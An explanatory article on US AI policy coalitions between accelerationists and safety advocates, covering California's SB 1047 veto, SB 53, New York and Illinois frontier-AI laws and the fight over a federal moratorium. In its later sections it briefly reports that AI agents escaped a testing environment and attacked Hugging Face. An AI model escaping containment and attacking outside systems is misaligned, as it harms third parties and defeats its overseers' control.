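# Accelerationists, safety advocates and the coalitions of AI policy: how broad alliances form and whether they hold

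## Who the accelerationists and safety advocates are, and how a policy coalition works

Artificial intelligence policy covers the laws, agency rules and voluntary commitments that shape how companies build and sell AI systems. In the United States, two loose camps have done much of the arguing over it since 2023. Accelerationists believe that faster AI development with few new rules serves the public best. Safety advocates want binding safeguards against severe harm from the most capable systems, including people losing control of them. Neither camp is large, so to pass or block laws, each has sought support from unions, child-safety groups, populists and companies, and occasionally from the other camp.

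### Where the two labels came from

In 2022 a few pseudonymous writers on Twitter began to call their outlook "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and had come to see AI catastrophe as one of the gravest dangers. That July, two of the writers, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, set out e/acc's premises in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Forbes later identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist. As Nadia Asparouhova observed in *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, the movement was surer of what it opposed than of what it wanted, and AI safety was one of the main things it opposed.

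Safety advocates set out their demands in the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. Its signers called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not do so quickly. The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures. Early signers included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the news site The Decoder. The letter does not use the word "safetyist", which some commentators now use for this camp.

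That October Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), publicly declared his belief in accelerationism, which he defined in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" (Andreessen, 2023). He listed "existential risk" among the ideas he blamed for demoralizing society, and he included the Beff Jezos and bayeslord accounts among his "patron saints".

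Many people reject one label or the other. Andreessen accepted "accelerationist" but denied that his creed was political. The journalist David Meyer (2023) considered it plainly political in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The signers of the pause letter wrote that they wanted no halt to AI development in general, only a step back from the race to ever-larger models, so the e/acc charge of "deceleration" fits them only in part. "Accelerationist" has also shifted from a name people chose for themselves to one that others give them. In *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, criticized President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws and traced it to "AI accelerationists"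 inside the administration, who may or may not use that name for themselves.

Mehlman and Perault (2024), in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*, sorted people by their confidence in government into "AI regulation optimists" and "AI regulation skeptics", since many who want rules are also optimistic about the technology. This puts a16z in the same group as the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group with which it had rarely agreed on technology policy. Both had told the UK Parliament that big AI companies might use talk of speculative risks to bend regulation in their own favor. These categories make an alliance that otherwise looks bizarre seem fairly natural, but unlike the usual labels, they don't capture how much weight a person gives to catastrophe.

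### What each camp believes

Andreessen argues that an economy can grow by adding people, using more natural resources or improving its technology. Because rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can sustain growth in the long run. He considers AI the most general technology of all, a universal problem solver, and argues that slowing it means people will die of illnesses and accidents it would have prevented. He counts such deaths as a form of murder. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep only about 2 percent of the value their inventions create, which would mean that the public has far more to lose from delay than the companies do.

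The e/acc writers add a reason to distrust regulators. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* they argue that society is too complex and changeable for anyone to steer from the top, because officials work from crude models and incomplete information, while markets run many experiments at once and keep what works. They draw on Fisher's theorem from population genetics, under which the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Rules that make everyone do the same thing reduce the variance and so, they say, slow adaptation. The theorem concerns living populations, and they apply it to companies and governments without showing that it holds there. Andreessen reaches the same conclusion more simply, from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners can never gather the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers.

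Accelerationists disagree on larger questions. Jezos and bayeslord say they have no particular loyalty to biological life and look forward to intelligence spreading on other substrates, while Andreessen calls technology pro-human and people "the ultimate resource". The officials Mehta had in mind argue more simply that the United States must remove obstacles to AI development to outcompete China.

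Safety advocates start from the concern that companies are racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, can understand, predict or reliably control. The pause letter's signers concluded that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that this confidence should grow with the size of the potential effects. This puts the burden of proof on developers. The signers wanted labs and independent experts to spend the pause writing shared, externally audited safety protocols. They also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. They cited human cloning and human germline modification as precedents, since societies had already chosen to hold both back. They also raised concerns well beyond catastrophe, asking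 whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and take over fulfilling jobs.

Which side has the stronger case depends largely on whether people could notice and repair mistakes made with powerful AI systems. If they could, waiting delays the benefits and prevents little harm, which favors the accelerationists. If some mistakes are permanent, a delay of months or years is a small sacrifice for reducing the risk. Andreessen thinks caution has already failed in the past. He blames the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology must be shown to be safe before anyone may use it, for stopping the spread of civilian nuclear power. But the history of one technology is weak evidence about another, and safety advocates expect AI to fail in ways that reactors do not.

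Despite their hostility, the two camps share a good deal. Andreessen expects an "intelligence takeoff", and the signers of the pause letter expect advanced AI to bring a profound change in the history of life on Earth. Both want the benefits, and the letter ends by hoping for a long "AI summer" in which society reaps the rewards and has time to adapt. Anton Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, argues that this common understanding of the technology separates the two camps from almost everyone else in politics, though he was urging them to strike a bargain and so had reason to emphasize what they share. His bargain relies on the fact that both camps often prefer a single national rule, even though they disagree about what it should contain. Accelerationists want one because complying with dozens of different state laws costs money. Safety advocates can want one because a federal law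 would reach every company that trains the most capable models.

### The groups that decide the outcome

Voters worry more about jobs and children's safety than about the dangers of the most advanced models, which gives the groups that speak for those concerns weight with politicians. Unions, child-safety groups and civil rights groups can all hold their positions without a theory of superintelligence. Unions mainly want protection for jobs and wages, and a say in how employers use AI. Child-safety groups want rules for chatbots and other products that minors use. Civil rights groups worry about automated decisions on matters such as housing and credit, where a biased system can shut people out.

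Populist conservatives distrust the power of large technology companies and often talk about AI as a threat to children, work and human dignity. They were already crossing party lines before AI became the issue. Mehlman and Perault cite the Republican senator Josh Hawley, who allied with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on antitrust, and the Republican Marsha Blackburn, who worked with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal on children's online safety.

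State legislators want to keep their power to respond to constituents. They considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and more than 100 became law. Mehta cites a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of American adults favored keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slow AI development, while 9 percent put speed first. The survey measures support for rules in general, so a legislator could cite it to defend almost any bill.

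AI companies want rules they can predict and afford, but they disagree about which rules those are. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, both suggested creating a federal agency for AI. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, warned that if such an agency issued licenses, it could protect the biggest developers from competition. Startup investors have the same fear. Which side a company takes on a rule may therefore depend less on its view of AI risk than on whether the rule would burden it more than its rivals.

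### Core beliefs, secondary beliefs and agreement without theory

Political scientists have a framework for working out which allies will stay together. In a chapter of *Theories of the Policy Process* (2007), Paul Sabatier and Christopher Weible divide beliefs into three layers. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how far to trust markets over government, which people mostly acquire in childhood. Policy core beliefs apply those values to one field. Secondary beliefs concern narrower matters, such as the details of a rule, a budget or one locality. People may refuse to compromise on policy core beliefs but compromise easily on secondary ones. Sabatier's example is the Lake Tahoe basin, where people who disagreed over developing or preserving the land might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes that erode badly.

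Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, define an advocacy coalition as a group of actors who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their behavior in a non-trivial way. By that definition, a pact between accelerationists and safety advocates is an agreement between two coalitions on a secondary matter, not a coalition itself. One of the framework's hypotheses is that people give up secondary beliefs before they admit weakness in core ones. If that is right, such a pact should survive disputes over thresholds and deadlines but fail when the text affects something one side will not trade. The evidence is mixed, however, as case studies have found both lasting membership and defection. Another hypothesis is that leaders of groups organized around a cause have less freedom to change position than leaders of groups organized around a material interest, so a trade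 association should compromise more easily than a movement.

Sabatier also describes a "devil shift", in which people remember defeats better than victories and come to see their opponents as more powerful and more wicked than they are. This helps alliances against a common enemy, because members overestimate the danger of doing nothing, but it makes any deal with that enemy harder.

People with different core beliefs can sign the same document by reaching what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), calls an incompletely theorized agreement. They settle on an outcome, perhaps with a modest reason for it, without having to agree on their deeper reasons. One person may want to protect endangered species out of duty to nature, another for the stability of ecosystems, and a third because an obscure plant may yield a medicine, and all of them can vote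 for the same statute. Drivers can likewise accept a 60 mph speed limit without sharing a theory of punishment. A central idea of Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) is that people divided by an abstraction can look for agreement on something more particular.

People can also agree on a principle but disagree about cases. Almost everyone thinks murder is wrong, for example, but people disagree about abortion. Legislators have often created agencies by agreeing that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving officials who had no part in the agreement to decide what those words mean. Agreeing on an outcome settles something for a coalition, but agreeing only on a principle postpones the dispute until someone drafts the text.

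*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applied Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorized agreement to AI policy. Stix and Maas wanted to reconcile researchers who worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, with researchers who worried about far more capable future systems. They thought such an agreement was suitable where a disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent, and they suggested joint work on military AI, AI-enabled disinformation, norms for publishing risky research, and protection from opaque systems that shape people's behavior. They assumed that a united community influences policymakers more than a divided one, and supported this with brief historical examples, including the scientific consensus against anti-ballistic missile systems that helped prepare the 1972 treaty limiting them.

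Stix and Maas acknowledged weaknesses in their proposal. An agreement that skips the underlying dispute is brittle because nobody has worked out where it stops applying, and it may collapse when AI changes. It is a stopgap, and it can cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Worst, careless drafting can leave only a vague principle, such as a call for responsible AI development, that commits nobody to anything. To prevent this, they suggest tying the agreement to something concrete, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. Stix and Maas were writing about two groups who both wanted AI policy to do more. Accelerationists often want it to do less, so an agreement that included them would have to bridge a wider disagreement.

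### Blocking, enacting and the outside option

A coalition that wants to block a proposal only has to agree that it is worse than the status quo. A coalition that wants to enact a policy has to find one text that every member prefers to the status quo and that no member will abandon for a version it likes better. Neighbors who unite to keep a nightclub out of their building may later disagree about whether the space should become a gym or a nursery.

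Leicht applies the point to AI, observing that unions and child-safety groups readily opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws because it would have blocked every group's preferred policy at once. Getting them to support a particular safety rule is much harder, since a group that cares about jobs can back a jobs bill instead. He also doubts that safety advocates can attach their clauses to other people's bills, because when a bill is close to passing and industry wants one provision removed, the easiest to cut is the one nobody else in the alliance cares about. This is a strategist's reasoning, separate from what political scientists have measured about broad lobbying coalitions.

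How long each member holds out for better terms depends on its outside option, meaning what it expects to get if it refuses the deal on offer. An employee with a second job offer can hold out for a raise more easily than one without. In politics the outside option is usually a forecast. A safety advocate who expects a friendlier Congress after the next election will turn down terms that look generous to someone who expects a less friendly one. Leicht thought that both camps wrongly believed they could win an open fight. Such beliefs are likely to prevent a deal even when it would leave both better off.

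### How a bill passes, and why state law reaches national companies

A bill becomes federal law when the House of Representatives and the Senate pass the same text and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. A committee in each chamber usually has to approve it first, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, which in practice means votes from both parties. A coalition that wants to block a bill needs to win at only one of these steps. Lawmakers sometimes get around them by adding a measure to a bill that has to pass, such as the annual defense act. States follow much the same process, with a governor in place of the president, but one party often controls both the legislature and the governorship.

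A state can regulate what companies sell to its residents, wherever the companies are based. A Texas developer has to obey California's law when it offers a chatbot to Californians. Making a separate version of a product for each state costs money, so the developer may apply the strictest state's rule everywhere, and a big state can end up setting something close to a national standard. Courts can strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state business or burden interstate commerce too heavily. Mehta accepts that the patchwork of state privacy laws is expensive for companies, especially small ones, but he finds little evidence so far that state AI laws have slowed AI development.

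Congress can end a patchwork of state AI laws through preemption, since a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws. How much it overrides depends on the drafting. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum, so it removes weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in place. Ceiling preemption removes the stricter ones. Safety advocates lose nothing by accepting a floor, but accelerationists gain little from it because the state laws they object to survive. Accelerationists gain much more from a ceiling, and safety advocates will want a strong federal rule in return. A moratorium bars states from making or enforcing AI laws for a fixed number of years, and it need not replace them with a federal rule.

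## California's frontier AI bills: the SB 1047 veto and the narrower laws that followed

California has so many AI companies and customers that it can come close to writing the national rules alone. According to Governor Gavin Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are there. That year Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote Senate Bill 1047, which would have placed binding safety duties on the developers of the largest models. The legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener, and New York and Illinois enacted similar laws.

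### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 applied only to very large models. A model had to be expensive to train and pass a computing threshold, which started at 10^26 operations according to *Guide to SB 1047* by the blogger thezvi. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the main duties. Before training began, the developer had to adopt a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down. It also had to assess the model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, with outside auditors checking its work. Companies that sold large amounts of computing power also had duties. The bill included protections for whistleblowers and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cloud for researchers who could not afford the machines that big companies use.

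In its early form, the bill would also have created a regulator, the Frontier Model Division. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the Division would have reviewed developers' certification reports every year. Developers would have signed the certifications under penalty of perjury, and the Attorney General could have taken violators to court. This would have let the state judge whether a company had been careful enough, whereas the laws that passed later mostly require companies to publish their practices and report problems.

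The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action campaigned together for SB 1047, but for partly different reasons. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of a nonprofit that warns of AI catastrophe. Economic Security California Action, in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), spoke of holding "Big Tech" accountable and gave CalCompute as much prominence as the safety rules. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also backed the bill (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*).

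Several of the largest AI developers fought SB 1047, and so did people who said they wanted AI regulation. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024 that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California", as quoted by the news site CoinGeek. Jennifer Barrera, president of the California Chamber of Commerce, called regulatory efforts on AI safety "critical" in a statement thanking Newsom for the veto (CalChamber, 2024). A business lobby can easily praise regulation in general after a particular bill has been vetoed, so her remark is weak evidence of common ground. Lofgren's objection is more informative, because it concerned where companies would go and did not address whether the dangers were real.

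### The August amendments

On 15 August 2024, Wiener rewrote much of the bill before the Assembly voted. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but improved its chances. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, went through the changes one at a time in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He presented them as improvements, but he specified which provisions were removed and which were kept.

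| Provision | Before | After | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties | Available for violations that had harmed nobody | Only for actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety | Developers who feared early enforcement |
| Certification | Under penalty of perjury, to the new regulator | Ordinary statements of compliance, to the Attorney General | Developers who feared prosecution over honest mistakes |
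| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, Government Operations, under a board of nine instead of five | Critics of the cost of a new bureaucracy |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" against severe harm | "Reasonable care" to prevent it | Developers who said nobody could prove a model safe |
| Court orders | Text named shutdown and deletion as remedies | No such mention, and conditions closer to existing law | Developers |
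| Fine-tuning (further training of someone else's model) | No permanent exemption | No duties below $10 million of computing | Open-source developers |
| Responsibility for misuse | Less clearly defined | Only harm that the developer caused or materially enabled | Developers whose models others might modify |
| Tests | Specified before training | Recorded before deployment | Developers, since testing changes as a model develops |
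| Prices | Uniform price schedules for developers and cloud providers | Dropped | Startups and larger companies |
| Whistleblower programs | Contractors needed their own | Contractors could use the developer's | Contractors |
| CalCompute | Outside the University of California | Inside it | Academic and open-source researchers |
| Safety protocols and audit reports | Sent to the Division | Published with redactions, and open to the Attorney General in full | The public |
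| Auditors | Optional guidance | Binding rules, and penalties for lying in a report | Safety advocates |

The last two changes made the bill stricter, and most of the others made it milder. The biggest concession was probably on civil penalties. Under the original text, the state could have punished a company for an inadequate safety protocol before anything went wrong. Under the 15 August version, it would have had to wait for harm or imminent danger, which matters a great deal to people who fear an irreversible catastrophe. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* explains that the new legal standard, "reasonable care", is probably less demanding for developers. But courts have applied it for centuries, so companies would have had a clearer idea of what the law required.

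Only one prominent opponent, Anthropic, appears to have softened its position. The company, which makes the Claude models, had objected to enforcement before harm occurred and to the Frontier Model Division, and had sent Wiener a detailed list of suggestions. He adopted many but not all of them, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom in a letter that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", according to TechYes. Amodei still complained that the Government Operations Agency could set binding requirements for auditors, as Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported. OpenAI remained opposed after the amendments, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in the same week that Amodei wrote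 to Newsom. The Chamber of Commerce also remained opposed.

Wiener had therefore given up a regulator and most early enforcement in return for one company's lukewarm letter. His concessions won so little because the opponents formed a blocking coalition, and any member who preferred no state law had nothing to gain from a milder one, however many objections Wiener addressed.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* on 28 August 2024, and the Senate passed it on 29 August (California Legislature, 2024). Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

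In his veto message, Newsom conceded much of Wiener's case. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that the state should not regulate such risks. But he objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power, so it would cover only the largest ones and give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller, specialized models that might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used that system in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

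Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored small models supports a wider law, while his complaint that it applied strict standards to basic functions supports a lighter one. Yet SB 53, which he signed in 2025, still singles out developers by size. It differs from SB 1047 mainly in requiring much less of them, so the burden on companies seems to explain better than the choice of threshold why he vetoed one bill and signed the other.

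### Transparency as the point of agreement

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, had opposed SB 1047, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI, had supported it. About two weeks after the veto, they published a joint proposal in Time, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, republished it the next day. Ball and Kokotajlo wrote that they still disagreed about the bill, but that in private conversation they had found wide agreement about the state of AI.

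Both were deeply uncertain how far AI would go in the next decade, and both thought the public had no way to find out, because the most advanced research was happening inside a few companies that rarely published it. An uninformed public might support foolish laws, or fail to support necessary ones. Worse, a system able to change the world could exist with only its makers and a few senior officials aware of it. Transparency would reduce both risks, so it can appeal to people who expect regulators to overreach as well as to people who expect catastrophe.

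They proposed four measures, any of which a government could require or companies could adopt voluntarily:

- When a company first sees a major new capability, as its own safety plan defines one, it tells the public that the capability exists. It need not say how it got there, and the government's AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
- Each company publishes the goals and principles it trains its models to follow.
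- Each company publishes its safety case, meaning its reasons for thinking that a model will behave as intended or at least will not cause a catastrophe. Regulators would not approve these documents. Outside scientists could read and criticize them.
- The law protects employees who report violations or extreme risks, starting from the wording in the final version of SB 1047.

This comes close to what Sunstein meant by an incompletely theorized agreement, because Ball and Kokotajlo agreed on particular acts of disclosure without resolving their disagreement over regulation. They called transparency "lower-downside" than other rules and more likely to win wide support. The fight over SB 1047 had also produced something both sides could use for the last measure, because they thought months of criticism had brought the bill's whistleblower clauses reasonably close to the ideal. However, neither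 had to give up much to reach the agreement, which did not require them to settle who would enforce the disclosures or what would happen to a company that published an alarming safety case and carried on.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* uses much the same reasoning. It says that people disagree about whether and when AI could pose catastrophic risks, and that published safety frameworks would give policymakers evidence on whether to regulate further. Each side can accept transparency in the hope that the evidence will support its view.

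### How SB 53 became law

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted leading experts to advise the state, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The group was led by the computer scientists Jennifer Chayes and Fei-Fei Li, and by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues (2025) warned that AI could cause "irreversible harm" without safeguards. They reported that developers had seen jumps in capabilities relevant to biological and other weapons since the group's first draft in March. Jackson (2025) reported in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* that they also wanted rules in proportion to the risk and light enough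 not to hold back innovation. They agreed with Newsom that size alone was a poor test of which models to regulate. They favored mandatory evaluation by outside parties, because companies do not always volunteer information about their testing and security.

The next month Ball proposed a different target for regulation. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), he and Ramakrishnan argued that the law should cover large AI developers as companies, instead of particular models or uses. SB 53 partly takes this approach. It puts its heaviest duties on companies with both large revenues and large models, which leaves out the startups whose investors had worried about SB 1047.

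Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025), called it the nation's first law on frontier model developers. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which the law defines to include events that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects whistleblowing employees. SB 53 omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement, compulsory audits and provisions on liability for catastrophic harm. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law as a compromise that requires transparency instead of regulatory control.

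SB 53 is also narrower than both earlier proposals. It includes whistleblower protection and something resembling a published safety case, but it does not require companies to announce new capabilities before release or to publish their models' training goals, as Ball and Kokotajlo had wanted. It also leaves out the independent evaluations that Newsom's experts had favored.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, a clearer commitment than its letter on SB 1047. SB 53's milder terms reduced opposition compared with 2024, but some opponents of SB 1047 still did not support it. OpenAI opposed SB 53 too, as Constantin (2026) recalled in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

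### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who wrote it, later became a target of AI industry campaign spending. Like SB 53, the act requires the largest developers to disclose and report. Unlike SB 53, it also requires one independent audit when a developer grows large enough for the law to apply, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

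Illinois went further with Senate Bill 315, which covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and places the heaviest duties on those earning over $500 million a year. From 2028 these companies must hire outside auditors every year, as National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains. They must also report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if people are in imminent danger. The state senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market, enough to create a national standard in practice while Congress was still debating whether to override such laws.

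Anthropic and OpenAI both supported Illinois's SB 315. TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected to the bill's audit requirement. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" with no national standards to guide them, CBS News reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The sponsors kept the requirement but amended the bill for Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency agency and Secure AI, an advocacy group that supported the audits. The amendments specified who could act as an auditor and protected trade secrets. Lawmakers also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028 and clarified that private citizens could not sue under the law.

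On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 by state senator Jerry McNerney and AB 1405 by assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Bauer-Kahan said that industry could not "simply grade its own homework", CBS News reported in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. AB 1405 sets up a public registry and, from 2029, bars anyone not on it from conducting audits under state law. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work or take a job in which a financial interest could affect their judgment. SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary rank of state-approved auditor, called an independent verification organization.

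Neither law requires an AI developer to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A company that hires one under SB 813 may benefit, because a court hearing a claim over harm from its model can treat the audit as relevant, though not conclusive. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that California was building its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still being developed, Xinhua reported in *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

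### Real agreement, or cheap agreement

Safety advocates and some of their former opponents may have found a real but narrow agreement on disclosure and written laws that stayed within it. Another possible reading is that companies and critics of regulation gave way only where doing so did them little harm.

There is good evidence that SB 53 required little change from leading developers. They already had safety plans, and Anthropic and OpenAI had published accounts of how they wanted their models to behave. Requiring them to publish such plans changed their work far less than letting the state judge their precautions would have. SB 53 also requires a report only when an incident involves death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and safety advocates complained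 that the threshold was too high to catch events of that kind. Stix and Maas had warned of this brittleness, which became apparent within a year of the signing.

Cost does not explain everything, though. The Business Software Alliance fought laws that compel no developer to do anything, and two of the companies that will have to pay for annual audits in Illinois supported the law. Their support is limited evidence, since the audits begin in 2028 and test only whether a company follows its own framework, which it is free to make undemanding. Still, the audits are a commitment that SB 53 did not require. Ball and Kokotajlo are the best case for real agreement. Neither was protecting a company from compliance costs, and when they published their proposal, there was no pending bill that either needed to save or defeat.

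Trade associations were harder to win over than individual companies in both states. This fits poorly with the advocacy coalition framework, which predicts that trade associations will bargain readily. One likely reason is that an association represents members who would gain nothing from a rule designed around the largest developers, whereas Anthropic could decide for itself that a particular text was good enough.

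Events then changed what companies were willing to accept. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face attack may have changed minds inside the company. The attack had also made stricter rules more likely whatever OpenAI said, and a company that expects regulation benefits from helping to write it. OpenAI's public position is consistent with both explanations.

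Newsom changed his mind too. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to study placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, a "kill switch" and wider incident reporting, some of which had been in the bill he vetoed. In 2024 he had asked for rules grounded in evidence, and the agents' escapes provided some of that evidence. Two months after the order, he took an 85-page plan to Washington and offered it as a template for federal law (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*, 2026). The plan would let the state order a dangerous system shut down if the developer would not act, and limit how much AI companies use AI to design more AI. It would also require independent auditors to test AI models and companies to report critical incidents within two days instead of fifteen.

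These measures would burden developers far more than disclosure does, so the response to them tests the two readings better than the response to any law already passed. Anthropic responded warmly but in general terms. Cuéllar, who had helped lead the 2025 expert group and was by then the company's chief global affairs officer, welcomed progress on issues such as independent evaluation, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised quick work on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Rob Wiblin, who supports the plan, noted in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that Becerra had not mentioned the limit on AI-run research, the part Wiblin most wanted to keep.

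Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's staff had drafted legislation and that he had asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office. Otherwise, he expected his successor to finish the job "five, six months later", he said in KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026). None of the proposals had become law when legislators prepared to return on 7 December.

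## The alliance that stopped a federal moratorium on state AI laws

Republicans in Congress tried to block state regulation of AI while Governor Newsom's experts were finishing their advice on how states should regulate it. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, by 215 to 214. One provision would have barred states from enforcing almost any law on AI for ten years. Its drafters had just reworded it to cover state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce, and had exempted laws that carry criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

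The R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, proposed a moratorium in 2024. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, raised it at a hearing in May 2025, as Nguyen recounts in the Verge article *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. Few people outside AI policy noticed the provision until the House passed it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia and then a prominent Trump supporter, admitted in June that she had not known it was in the 940-page bill and would have voted no. The bill passed by one vote, so her opposition would have defeated it unless party leaders had found another vote.

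Republicans put the ban in a budget bill because the Senate can pass such bills through a procedure called reconciliation, which requires a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. They held 53 seats, so they needed no Democratic votes. But the Senate's Byrd Rule bars from these bills any provision that has little to do with federal spending or revenue. To get around it, Cruz made the ban a funding condition, under which states that regulated AI would lose access to a federal broadband fund.

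### The case for one rulebook

Supporters of the moratorium doubted that a company could sensibly follow fifty sets of rules. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Cruz that he found it very hard to imagine how his company would do so (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, told Fortune (2025) that AI ignores state borders and that the Constitution leaves interstate commerce to the federal government. Others feared losing ground to China. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation told StateScoop that China's government follows a coordinated national strategy. Supporters also argued that a pause would give Congress time to write a national law before companies had spent heavily on complying with state ones.

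Some conservatives argued to colleagues who wanted to protect states' rights that, because companies tend to follow the strictest big state, leaving AI regulation to the states means leaving it to California and New York. Digital Liberty's *The Senate misses its moment on AI* presents a vote against the moratorium as a vote to empower Sacramento. This is probably the best argument for the moratorium, because a Texan who dislikes California's rules can't vote there.

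In May 2025, Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by up to $269 billion over ten years. By November, the figure had more than doubled in CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws*.

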